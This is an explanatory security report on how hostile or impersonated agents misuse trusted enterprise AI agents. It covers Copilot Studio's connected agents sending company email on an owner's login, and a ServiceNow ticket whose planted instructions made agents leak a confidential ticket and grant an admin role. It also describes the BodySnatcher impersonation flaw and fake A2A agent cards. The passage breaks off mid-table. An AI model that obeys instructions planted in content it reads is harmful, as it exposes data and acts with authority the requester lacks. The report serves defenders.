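# Malicious agents that impersonate or attach to legitimate enterprise agents: attacks, detection and audit gaps

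## What is an enterprise agent, and whose identity does it use?

An enterprise agent is software built around a large language model and connected to a company's data and services, so that it can carry out work as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to handle support requests, look up records, open tickets and send messages. Each of these actions needs a login to another system, such as the mail server or the customer database. Much of an agent's security depends on whose login that is and who can cause the agent to use it.

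A company might have a customer-support agent on its website that answers customers' questions using the product manuals. The agent can also send email from the support mailbox, an address on the company's own domain. *Connected Agents*, from the security vendor Zenity Labs, builds an agent of this kind and notes that its email has to come from the company's mailbox rather than the user's, since the message is supposed to be from customer support. This is an ordinary business requirement, but it means that people with no right to use the support mailbox must be able to make the agent send email from it.

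The support agent is a trusted agent, meaning an AI agent that a company deployed and gave access to email, data or other tools. A hostile agent is one whose instructions or credentials an attacker controls.

### The parts of an agent

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, an agent coordinates language models with instructions, context, knowledge sources, topics, tools, inputs and triggers. The instructions are the builder's standing description of the agent's job and limits. Knowledge sources are the documents and databases the agent uses to answer questions, such as product manuals. A topic is a part of a conversation that the builder has planned in advance, such as one about opening hours. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email or querying a customer database. A trigger starts the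 agent and can be a customer's message, an event such as a new ticket, or a schedule.

When an enterprise agent sends an email, the host software sends it at the model's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the sequence. The host software gives the model a set of tool definitions, and the model outputs a structured call. The host software executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step. The mail server therefore receives a properly authenticated request from the host software, but that request need not show which text led the model to make the call.

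The model reads its instructions, the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool results all as text, and an attacker who can write into any of them may be able to steer the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Microsoft therefore regards an agent's topics, tools and knowledge sources as its attack surface as well as its components.

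### Agents that call other agents

Multi-agent platforms let one agent hand work to another. The calling agent requests the work, and the called agent carries it out with its own tools. For example, a sales agent could ask the support agent to email a customer a delivery notice, so the company doesn't need to build a second email tool.

In Copilot Studio, one agent can call another only if both are in the same environment. An environment is a subdivision of a tenant (a company's separate space in a cloud service) where staff build agents that share resources. According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, the called agent's owner must also have published it and left it open to connections, which is the default. The builder of the calling agent must own the called agent or have it shared with them. The builder can then edit the short description that guides when the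 calling agent invokes the called agent. The calling agent sends the conversation history with its request unless the builder turns this off.

None of these conditions concerns the email tool itself. A builder who meets them can use the support agent's capabilities under whatever login its tools use. Zenity Labs demonstrated that a hostile agent connected this way could send email from the company's domain.

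### Tokens, permissions and consent

Programs in cloud services generally identify themselves with tokens instead of passwords. Under OAuth, the common standard, an authorization server issues a token, and a program presents it to the service it needs to use. The token has a subject, which is the account whose rights it conveys, and an audience, which is the service that should accept it. Many tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that a program can present a bearer token without further proof that it is entitled to use it. Anyone who steals such a token can use it until it expires.

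Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions from application permissions. A delegated permission lets a program act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. An application permission lets it act with no user present and reach everything the permission covers. For example, permission to read all files covers the files that the signed-in user can open if it is delegated, but every file in the tenant if it is an application permission. Consent is a user's or administrator's approval of such access for an application or agent. Users can consent to some delegated permissions for their own data, but application permissions generally need an administrator's consent.

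The delegated form of Mail.Send, Microsoft's permission for sending email, lets a program send from the signed-in user's mailbox. With the application form, a program can send as any user in the organization, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. A company that gave its support agent the application form so it could send from one mailbox would also let it send as the chief executive. Administrators can restrict the program to selected mailboxes, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that under time pressure they may grant access without that restriction.

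### Four identities for one email

The support agent's email tool could run under any of four identities. The choice determines who can get a message sent from the mailbox and which name appears in the mail system's audit log, the record a company keeps of who did what and when, for investigation and compliance.

| Identity behind the email tool | Who can cause the email | Account that the mail system records |
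|---|---|---|
| The asking user's | Users who may themselves send from the support mailbox | The asking user |
| The owner's credentials | Anyone who can invoke the agent | The owner |
| A shared service account | Anyone who can invoke any agent with an email tool on that account | The service account |
| The agent's own identity | Anyone who can invoke the agent | The agent |

Several vendors have the agent use the identity of the person asking. Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* describes employee agents as logged in as the person they help. This is also the default in *Agent identity*, from the workplace-agent vendor Glean, and in ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. Of the four arrangements, this one limits access most tightly, because the agent can do nothing the user couldn't already do. Attribution is weaker, and Glean concedes that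 the agent's actions are indistinguishable from the user's in connected systems.

Using the user's identity does not work for the support agent. A customer on the website has no account in the company's mail system, and even an employee would need permission to send from the support mailbox. Agents that run on a schedule at night are also a problem because there is no user to sign in.

The usual way around this is to use the owner's credentials, the stored login of the person who built the agent. The agent's tools then use that login no matter who is asking. Copilot Studio allows both end-user and owner's credentials by default, and Microsoft warns that owner's credentials may let a user do things that only the owner's account is permitted to do. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists the practice as a privilege escalation risk. An administrator can turn off owner's credentials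 for a whole environment. Every tool then requires the user to sign in live, and agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail.

Suppose a support manager built the agent and connected its email tool with the manager's own login. When a website visitor prompts the agent to send a message, the mail system treats it as the manager's. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, calls this combination of public access and a stored login an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". The post promotes a product, but the problem it describes doesn't depend on that product. One team may approve the public website and another the manager's mailbox rights, and neither approval looks wrong by itself. Shamir adds that a co-author with editing rights could rewrite the agent's instructions while its tools still run under someone else's login.

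In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, recipients can see who actually sent a message if the sender used the Send on Behalf permission, but not if the sender used Send As. If the manager uses Send As rights to send from the support mailbox, the customer sees only the support address.

A shared service account belongs to no individual, and one or more agents use it. Glean recommends service credentials for agents that take significant actions. An administrator decides what the credential can reach, it stays valid after an employee's session ends, and Glean's log records the triggering user or schedule next to the action. Without that record, if the sales agent and the support agent both send mail through one account, an investigator cannot tell from the mail system's log which agent sent a given message or who asked for it.

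The last choice is an agent identity, a directory account issued to an agent, with its own permissions. Microsoft describes agent identities in Entra, its directory service, as accounts without credentials. The credential belongs to a blueprint, the template that creates agent identities and authenticates them. Each agent identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. An agent that needs a mailbox can also receive a user account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a preview product, describes agents with their own mailboxes and places in the organizational chart. Microsoft recommends giving every agent a separate identity, so that a company can trace or disable one without disturbing the others, and creating user accounts only for agents whose work requires them.

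Giving an agent its own identity makes clear which agent sent the email, but not who was behind the request. It also does not by itself stop a hostile agent from making a request. Vendors' terminology can be misleading, since Glean uses "agent identity" for an agent that runs on a service credential.

Delegation is authority that a person or service passes to an agent, which may pass it on to further agents. The standard by Jones and colleagues distinguishes it from impersonation, in which a program is indistinguishable from the user whose rights it holds. Under delegation, the program keeps a separate identity, and the token can name the user as subject and the program as actor. Entra can issue such tokens with an agent identity as the actor. However, the standard lets each authorization server decide whether to issue them, and McGuinness (2026) observes in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor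 Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

In a chain of agents, later access checks can also ignore the user who made the request. ServiceNow's platform checks the person who invokes the first agent against that agent's access list. For each later component, it checks the identity under which the previous one ran. An employee with few rights may be allowed to invoke an agent that runs as a privileged "AI user", ServiceNow's term for a dedicated account with fixed roles. The platform then checks the AI user's roles, not the employee's, against the next agent's access list.

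### The confused deputy

This is an old problem in computer security. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

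Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, which it had no way to keep apart. The support agent has the same problem when its email tool runs on the owner's credentials, because the right to use the mailbox comes from the owner but the recipient and wording can come from anyone. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize writing to it. A user could then direct output only to a file for which they held a capability.

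Running tools under the asking user's login partly solves the confused deputy problem, because callers must use their own authority, but it does not deal with prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted content, such as the body of an incoming email, causes the agent to act with the authority of the person it is working for. That person may be allowed to send from the support mailbox, but someone else may have written the instruction the agent follows. The instruction could come from almost anything the agent reads, whereas the compiler took its file name from one known place.

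### Four routes for an attacker

An attacker has four main routes to the support mailbox, or to any other access that agents hold. The routes differ in what the attacker needs to start.

An attacker may connect a hostile agent to a trusted one inside the company's own platform. To do this, the attacker needs an account that can build agents in the right environment. Zenity Labs gives the examples of a guest user and an employee about to leave. The trusted agent then responds to the hostile agent's requests as its owner configured it to.

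An attacker can steer a trusted agent without using a hostile agent. The attacker can plant text in a ticket, email or document that the agent will read, which requires only a channel that outsiders can write to. A support agent has such a channel by design. The attacker can also send a request that the platform wrongly accepts as coming from a real user, which depends on a weakness in how the platform identifies the sender.

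An attacker can pose as a legitimate outside agent by running a system elsewhere and getting the company, or one of its agents, to accept it. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for communication between agents, each agent advertises its name, skills and address in a machine-readable agent card, and an attacker can write one too. People can also accept an impostor when an outside application asks for their consent, because they have to rely mainly on the list of permissions and the publisher's details.

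Finally, the attacker may obtain an official identity in the company's directory, for instance by taking over a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that compromising a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. The attacker's tokens are then genuine, and a mail server that checks them will match them to an agent the company registered.

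## How can a hostile agent send email through a trusted one?

Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature lets one agent use another agent's tools. Zenity Labs used it to send email from a company's support address without the mailbox's password or an access token. The hostile agent passed a request to the support agent, whose email tool already had access to the mailbox.

Zenity sells security and monitoring for AI agents, including an integration with Copilot Studio, and the post promotes these products. Microsoft's documentation confirms most of the mechanism but also shows that the attack needs more than the post suggests.

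### The demonstration

In Zenity Labs' example, the support agent's email tool runs on the owner's credentials, and the model decides when to use it. Copilot Studio turns on the setting that lets other agents connect, and the owner leaves it on when publishing the agent.

The attacker is a departing employee or a guest user (an outsider the company has let into its tenant) with access to the same environment. The attacker builds an agent, adds the support agent to it and has the new agent request that emails be sent. Copilot Studio passes each request to the support agent, whose model selects the email tool. The tool logs in as the owner and sends the message.

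The company's own mail service sends the email, so the attacker doesn't need to forge an address. Zenity Labs warns that attackers could send phishing and misinformation in the company's name, and that spam could lead other mail systems to block the company's domain. It describes a single working case and doesn't report how often the support agent complied or whether stricter instructions would have prevented this.

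The attacker can use the owner's login only through the tools the owner set up. If the support agent can send email but not read it, the attacker can't read the mailbox either. But the setting can also expose an agent's knowledge sources and topics, so a hostile agent connected to an internal sales agent might obtain customer information.

### Why Copilot Studio lets agents share tools

Microsoft designed the feature so that companies would not have to build the same thing repeatedly. Its release plan describes one agent using another that a different team may have built and may still manage. Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026) also argues for reuse in retrieving data and applying business rules.

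Several specialized agents may also work better than one large agent because each has fewer tools to choose from. A model chooses among tools by their names and descriptions, and Microsoft warns that its choices can get worse when an agent has more than 30 to 40 tools, topics and other agents to choose from. Microsoft cites its own website assistant, in which separate agents handle subjects such as Azure and pricing while a main agent coordinates them.

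Copilot Studio also offers child agents, which exist only inside a main agent. Microsoft's *Add other agents (preview)* recommends them when one small team manages everything and nobody else needs to reuse the parts. Connected agents are for separate teams, and each keeps its own settings. The builder of a sales agent can usefully have the support agent send an email without holding any rights to the support mailbox, but the attack depends on the same arrangement.

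### Who can connect to the support agent

Zenity Labs gives two different rules for who can connect to an agent. It says that the setting exposes an agent to all other agents in the environment, which would mean that anyone who can build agents there could carry out the attack. But it also says that a person with Editor permission on an agent can connect their own agent to it. If that permission is required, the owner must already have given the attacker access to the support agent.

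As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation supports the narrower rule, that the builder must own the called agent or have shared access to it. According to the same page, any agent can connect to another in its environment by default. Both statements can be true if the setting determines whether an agent accepts connections and sharing determines which agents a builder can add.

It is unclear when this requirement began. In a localized version of the page from January 2026, Microsoft listed the other conditions for connecting agents but not this one, though that version may have lagged behind the English one. Zenity Labs had already described the Editor rule by the end of 2025, so Microsoft may have been late to document an existing restriction.

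It is also unclear what kind of sharing lets a builder connect to an agent. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* describes sharing for chat, which can be with individuals, a security group or the whole organization, and sharing for authoring, which can only be with individuals. Those individuals can then edit the agent, publish it and share it further. Zenity Labs' reference to Editor permission suggests that a builder needs authoring access. If chat access were enough, sharing the support agent with the whole organization would let every builder in its environment connect to it.

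A person with authoring access could misuse the support agent without building a second one, because co-authors can rewrite an agent's instructions, as Shamir pointed out. Microsoft also notes that people can run a shared agent's automated workflows from the test panel even if they don't have access to those workflows.

Connecting a hostile agent also leaves the support agent unchanged, so the owner has no suspicious edit to notice. Zenity Labs found that Copilot Studio gave owners no way to see which agents had connected to theirs, and that the support agent's activity page stayed empty when another agent called it. The attacker can also open the hostile agent to people who have no access to the support agent.

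### What else the attack needs

The attack depends on several other choices by the company and the support agent's owner. The table combines Microsoft's rules for connecting agents with the conditions required to send an email of the attacker's choosing in Zenity Labs' example.

| Precondition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The attacker can build agents in the support agent's environment | The attacker has no agent that can connect |
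| The attacker owns the support agent or has it shared with them | The attacker cannot add it to the hostile agent |
| The owner has published the support agent | The attacker cannot add it |
| The support agent accepts connections | The attacker cannot add it |
| The support agent has no connected agents of its own | Copilot Studio does not let another agent connect to it |
| The email tool uses the owner's credentials or another stored login | The tool asks the hostile agent's user to sign in and sends only what that user may send |
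| The model can fill in the recipient and the text | The attacker cannot choose who receives the email or what it contains |
| The support agent's model selects the email tool | No email goes out |

An employee can easily meet the first condition if the support agent is in the tenant's default environment. Microsoft automatically gives users there the Environment Maker role, which lets them build. In other environments, an administrator controls who has the role.

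Guests face more obstacles than a departing employee. Microsoft says that before guests can build in Power Apps, a related tool for making business applications, an administrator has to open up the directory's guest settings, allow guests to build, and give each guest the Environment Maker role. Microsoft also limits authoring access to individuals in the organization, which may exclude guests. Zenity Labs doesn't explain how its guest would get past these restrictions, so the departing employee is the more plausible attacker, particularly one who has worked on the support agent.

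Whether the mailbox is exposed depends mostly on which login the email tool uses. If the tool used the login of the user making the request, as Microsoft recommends for sensitive environments, the hostile agent could still connect, but its user could send from the support address only if they already had permission. A company can therefore leave connections on without exposing the mailbox in this way, as long as the email tool has no stored login.

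The email tool must also be flexible enough to be useful to the attacker. Microsoft describes agents whose model chooses the recipient and writes the message when it sends the email, and says builders often leave the recipient unrestricted. If the support agent could only send a fixed delivery notice to the address on an existing order, the attacker might trigger unwanted notices but could not write a phishing email.

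The last condition is harder for a company to rely on. The called agent's model decides how to handle a request using its own instructions and tools, so it might refuse an unusual one. But a support agent's job is to email people, so a request to email a customer may look ordinary.

### Opening the hostile agent to anyone

So far, the person using the hostile agent has needed an account in the company's tenant. The attacker can try to remove that requirement by publishing the hostile agent with the "No authentication" option. Microsoft warns that anyone with the link can then chat with the agent.

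A stranger could type a request into the hostile agent, which would pass it to the support agent. The email tool would then send the message under the owner's login. Neither the stranger nor the attacker returning later would need an account. Zenity Labs adds that an attacker could start the agent from Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows.

If a tool uses its owner's stored login, an agent without sign-in can give visitors the owner's access through that tool. Microsoft's documentation says that such an agent can reach only public information and resources, but that describes only what a visitor's own identity allows. In its February 2026 post on agent security, Microsoft warned that agents without sign-in could expose internal information and allow unintended actions.

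Zenity Labs says public access can make the attack worse, but it doesn't show a stranger sending an email. The support agent's sign-in rules might stop the stranger. Microsoft notes that, depending on the authentication setup, a builder may need to share the called agent with the calling agent's users for it to work. In a separate example about activity records, an agent named "Public Faced Agent" called one named "Important Sales Assistant", but Zenity Labs doesn't state whether either required sign-in.

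If the support agent is already on a public website, strangers can directly ask it to send an email, so a public hostile agent is less useful to an attacker. It would be more useful against an internal agent that outsiders can't otherwise reach, but sign-in rules are more likely to block the request there. Microsoft doesn't specify which combinations of settings would let an anonymous request through.

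Public access could also let the attack continue after an employee leaves. Microsoft warns that agents may keep running after the company has deactivated their owner's account. Closing the employee's account would not necessarily shut down the hostile agent, and it would not affect the support manager's login, which the email tool uses.

### Microsoft's response and the current defaults

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to Zenity Labs' post. The closest thing to a response is Microsoft's February 2026 post, which lists ten common mistakes in setting up agents. Three are relevant here: using the owner's credentials, removing sign-in, and letting the model choose where email goes. The list does not include Connected Agents. Microsoft says it repeatedly sees such mistakes in real companies but gives no figures.

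Copilot Studio also scans agents for risky settings and warns builders before they publish. The table below compares the defaults that matter for the attack with the warnings Microsoft describes for this scan.

| Setting | Default | Change that triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Connections from other agents | On | None listed |
| Login used by tools | The asking user's | Switching to the owner's credentials |
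| Sign-in for people using the agent | Required | Removing the requirement |
| Sharing | No one | Sharing with the whole organization |

Only the connection setting is open by default. That alone is not enough for the attack, because an agent that keeps the other three defaults would not give an attacker access to the owner's mailbox. But a support agent that emails customers who have no company account can't keep all three. Its builder has a legitimate reason to ignore some of the warnings, and none of the listed warnings is about connections.

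The default login is also less certain than the table suggests. Microsoft's February post says that tools use the asking user's credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the owner's. Some owners may therefore have exposed their login without deciding to.

Connections between agents seem to have been on by default since the preview. Microsoft's release plan put Connected Agents in public preview on June 16, 2025 and scheduled general availability for November 30, 2025. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists agent linking among that November's features. The documentation listed the default as on in August 2025, before Zenity Labs' post became widely known, and still did in January and April 2026.

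Since then, Microsoft has introduced a second way to build agents in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, existing agents still work as before, but builders can't move them to the new version. *Agents overview* includes connected agents in the new version but does not give their default. A company therefore can't assume that the default documented for the classic version also applies to agents built in the new one.

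Microsoft has been slower to finish the control that lets administrators block owners' credentials. A notice reposted by the IT company itelio gave October 30, 2025 as the start of general availability. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap entry from July 2, still listed the control as in development, with a date of August 2026. A later notice, also from itelio, set the date at August 25, 2026, with the block off by default.

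### Has anyone used this attack?

Several news reports said criminals were already using the attack. Cyber Security News's *Hackers Exploit Copilot Studio’s New Connected Agents Feature to Gain Backdoor Access* said attackers were "already exploiting" the feature and attributed this to Zenity Labs. Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* made a similar claim, as did the headline of Rewterz's *Copilot Studio Connected Agents Exploited by Hackers for Backdoor Access* (2025).

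Zenity Labs reported a scenario and a test it called a "simple POC" (proof of concept), not a real attack, and it named no victim. The Cyber Security News article describes "threat actors" compromising support agents, but it also calls these demonstrations proof-of-concept and gives no other evidence of a real attack. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, correctly reported that researchers had demonstrated the attack and that attackers could potentially use it.

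The press reports contain other mistakes. Cyber Security News and Digital Watch say agents can share tools across environments, but the feature connects Copilot Studio agents only within one environment. Cyber Security News also says Zenity Labs urged Microsoft to turn the feature off by default, but in its post, Zenity Labs advised owners to turn it off before publishing their agents.

Zenity Labs tells companies to assume that anyone on the internet can anonymously reach any agent that accepts connections. This advice is cautious. Access is not normally that open, because an attacker still has to meet Microsoft's conditions. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible when those conditions hold, but not how many companies meet them. No victim is known, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because the support agent's owner can see so little.

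## Can an attacker use trusted agents without connecting one of their own?

The security vendor AppOmni demonstrated two ways to misuse trusted agents without building a hostile one. Both were on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support tickets and other internal requests. In November 2025, AppOmni showed that a user with few rights could plant instructions in a ticket and have an administrator's agents carry them out. In January 2026, it disclosed BodySnatcher, a flaw that let an outsider with no account pose as an administrator and give orders to agents directly.

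Both findings concern Now Assist, ServiceNow's generative AI features, and come from Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research. AppOmni has a commercial interest in them. In the same month as the ticket finding, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks prompt injection in Now Assist.

### How a planted ticket recruits another agent

In second-order prompt injection, an attacker stores instructions in a record, and they take effect when an agent later reads the record for someone else. On ServiceNow, the attacker can also reach the tools of agents that never read the record, because Now Assist agents can find one another without a builder connecting them.

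AppOmni lists three conditions for this discovery, all met by default: the language model must support it, the agents must belong to the same team, and each agent must be marked as discoverable. ServiceNow groups agents into one team when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant, and marks them as discoverable when the company publishes them. AppOmni says users often don't realize the agents have been grouped.

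If an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable helper among the team's discoverable agents. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this as a way to complete complex work. As a result, text that changes an agent's task can also change which other agents join in.

Costello tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorized incident tickets. The other could read, create and update many kinds of task records. To act as the attacker, Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket with planted instructions in its description. When the administrator used the categorizing agent on that ticket, the instructions triggered the record agent too, and it copied the contents of a confidential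 ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

In other tests, Costello had agents give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, send the contents of records outside the company. As in the Connected Agents attack, the attacker can use a trusted agent's email tool, but AppOmni used it to steal data and doesn't report sending phishing emails. AppOmni gives no success rate for any of the tests.

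### Whose privileges apply at each step?

Now Assist agents use the asking user's identity by default, so in Costello's test the administrator's rights passed from one agent to the next.

| Step | Rights in use |
|---|---|
| The attacker files a ticket with planted text | The attacker's |
| The categorizing agent reads the ticket | The administrator's |
| The record agent opens the confidential ticket | The administrator's |
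| The record agent copies its contents into the attacker's ticket | The administrator's |
| The attacker opens their own ticket | The attacker's |

Every access check passes correctly because the administrator is allowed to open the confidential ticket and the attacker is allowed to open their own. None of the checks cover who wrote the instruction. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the administrator's agents as the deputy.

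TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. In the test that AppOmni describes in detail, however, both agents had the administrator's rights and differed only in their tools. The damage therefore depends on which user triggers the injected prompt and which agents are in the team. A help-desk worker who can open few records would expose much less than an administrator, unless one of the agents runs under a privileged account of its own.

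### Why the injection protection did not stop it

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test. It is part of Now Assist Guardian, which examines requests to language models and their responses. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* explains that the detector is a language model trained on known techniques, such as role playing and persuasion, and that it may miss some attempts. ServiceNow doesn't say the detector checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request.

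The detector may also have detected the attack without blocking it. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* said the protection detected and logged attempts, and administrators could choose to block them too. AppOmni doesn't say whether blocking was on or whether the attempt was logged. The test therefore shows that turning on the protection was not enough to stop the attack, but not whether blocking would have stopped it.

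ServiceNow has since documented a stricter default, but its pages are inconsistent. In March 2026, the English version of the page said the default was to block and log attempts for most built-in AI functions. The German version with the same date still described the default as logging, as did the Guardian page. Administrators need to check the setting on their own system.

### ServiceNow's reply

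ServiceNow's security team told AppOmni that the behavior was intended, and ServiceNow updated the documentation inside the product. According to The Hacker News, the new text states the risks of these settings more clearly, but neither The Hacker News nor AppOmni quotes it.

At least one relevant ServiceNow page still does not mention that another agent can recruit a discoverable agent. In May 2025, *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* said that a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user has said. The March 2026 equivalent, *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, says the same. An administrator deciding whether to leave the setting on would not learn about the risk from either version.

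Costello agreed that this was expected behavior and not a bug, and told The Hacker News that it was alarming for that reason. Costello thinks companies that have not looked closely at their settings are probably already at risk.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Administrators need agents that can read tickets from people with fewer rights, and an agent limited to the ticket author's rights often couldn't do the administrator's work. Companies can also change all the settings involved. AppOmni itself says the attack works only when the agents' tools run without human approval.

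Even if the software worked as intended, its defaults may not be safe. The administrator in Costello's test wanted a ticket categorized, and the company may never have decided that the categorizing agent should be able to call on the record agent. ServiceNow is more cautious about outside agents in at least one case. Its documentation for a built-in agent, *Skill discovery AI agent*, says that third-party agents can't use that agent unless the company turns on access.

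ServiceNow has also tightened the design since. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the December 2025 release made role masking, which limits an agent to some of the invoking user's roles, a required part of setting up agents. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that without it, agents inherit all of the user's roles, which may increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure. This is similar to AppOmni's complaint, although ServiceNow doesn't connect the two. Role masking would have prevented the copying only if it had removed the role needed to open the confidential ticket, and a general record agent may need that role for its normal work.

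Another change, the access lists described in ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes*, helps less. The lists control who can discover and start an agent, and ServiceNow says that newly activated systems deny access unless a list allows it. But they check the person who invokes the agent, who in Costello's test was the administrator and would normally be on the list.

### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow treated BodySnatcher as a vulnerability and fixed it. The flaw was in the connection between outside software and Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Employees can use the chatbot from services such as Slack, which forward their messages to the platform. The platform has to verify that each service is genuine and identify the employee who is writing.

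AppOmni found two flaws in the connections ServiceNow had added for outside AI agents. The connections used the same secret in every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could pass as legitimate software at any affected company. They also accepted an email address alone as proof of the user's identity. An attacker with the secret and an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator, bypassing the company's single sign-on and multifactor authentication.

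AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly limited by itself. For instance, an attacker could send support staff a misleading message, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. Now Assist made the flaw much more serious because the same interface could start AI agents. The chatbot's interface led to the same internal workflow as ServiceNow's dedicated interface for outside agents, but without requiring an account. The workflow would run any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel.

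Costello used a powerful record-management agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer with the application. Posing as an administrator, Costello had the agent create a user account and give it the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in. The agent asked for approval before making each change, but the platform identified Costello as the administrator and accepted Costello's approval.

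Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports that the researchers could create an AI agent with escalated privileges. In the attack AppOmni describes, the attacker used an existing agent to create a user account and did not need a new agent.

### Affected versions and the fix

AppOmni lists these versions of the two applications involved:

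| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), is consistent with the fixed versions but starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26. A company still running 5.0.24 or 5.0.25 should assume it is affected. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It classified the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), although in AppOmni's account the weak identity checks let the attacker in.

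AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. AppOmni says that cloud customers don't need to do anything. That may not be true for all of them, because the catalogue entry also mentions updates provided to "hosted customers with unique configurations" and urges customers to apply them if they haven't already.

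ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the record-management agent. AppOmni warns that companies may have the same weaknesses in integrations they built themselves, and may have built equally powerful agents.

Neither attack has a known victim. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow found no evidence that anyone had exploited BodySnatcher before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in January 2026. The AI Agent Index, which collects safety information about agent products, classes the ticket finding as risk research, not an incident.

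### Comparison with a connected hostile agent

The attacks differ in the access they need and in the traces they leave.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What a defender could see |
|---|---|---|
| Connected hostile agent in Copilot Studio | An account that can build agents in the right environment and has access to the trusted agent | The hostile agent itself, but nothing on the trusted agent's activity page |
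| Planted ticket in ServiceNow | Text that a trusted agent will read | The ticket, and records of the agents and tools that ran for the administrator |
| BodySnatcher, before the fix | The shared secret and the email address of a privileged user | A conversation and changes to records, apparently by that user |

Planting a ticket requires the least access, but the attacker has little control over what happens next, because someone with enough rights has to use an agent on that ticket and the team has to include an agent with suitable tools. With a connected agent, the attacker can choose when to send a request and can try again if the trusted agent refuses. BodySnatcher gave an outsider similar control without an account. ServiceNow could fix that flaw with an update, but the other two attacks depend on features that the vendors still offer and on how each company configures them.

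ServiceNow gives defenders more evidence than Zenity Labs found in Copilot Studio. It keeps tables of agents' plans, tasks, messages and tool use, and the tool records are available for 13 months. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. In Costello's test, a request to categorize one ticket ended with an agent copying the contents of another, a mismatch that this comparison should reveal. The cause would be harder to find, because the planted instructions told the agent to put the stolen text in the same field that held them, so an investigator might need an earlier version of the ticket.

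The same comparison would be less useful against BodySnatcher, because the task and the tools matched. The attacker openly asked for a new administrator account, and the agent created one. A defender would have had to notice the unexpected account or ask the administrator whether they had made the request.

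## How can an outside agent pass itself off as a legitimate one?

Enterprise agents can also send work to agents that other organizations run. For example, the support agent might ask a courier's agent where a customer's parcel is. An attacker who gets a hostile agent accepted in place of the courier's receives whatever the support agent sends, and can send back text for the support agent's model to read. The hostile agent made the call in Zenity Labs' attack, but one that receives the call may also be able to make the calling agent use its tools.

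Most research on this kind of impersonation concerns A2A, which Google released in April 2025 and contributed to the Linux Foundation that June.

### How agents find each other under A2A

An agent's operator publishes its agent card as a file, usually at a standard address on the operator's domain. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in version 1.0 of the format, eight of them required. Some fields, such as the agent's network address and the login methods it accepts, are for software. Others, including the agent's name, description and list of skills with example requests, are free text for a model to read.

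The table follows the support agent as it looks for a courier's agent and sends it a task.

| Step | What has to be true for the step to be safe |
|---|---|
| The support agent gets the address of a card | The address belongs to the courier |
| It fetches the card | The courier wrote the card, and nobody has replaced it |
| Its software puts the card's free text into the model's context | The text only describes the courier's agent |
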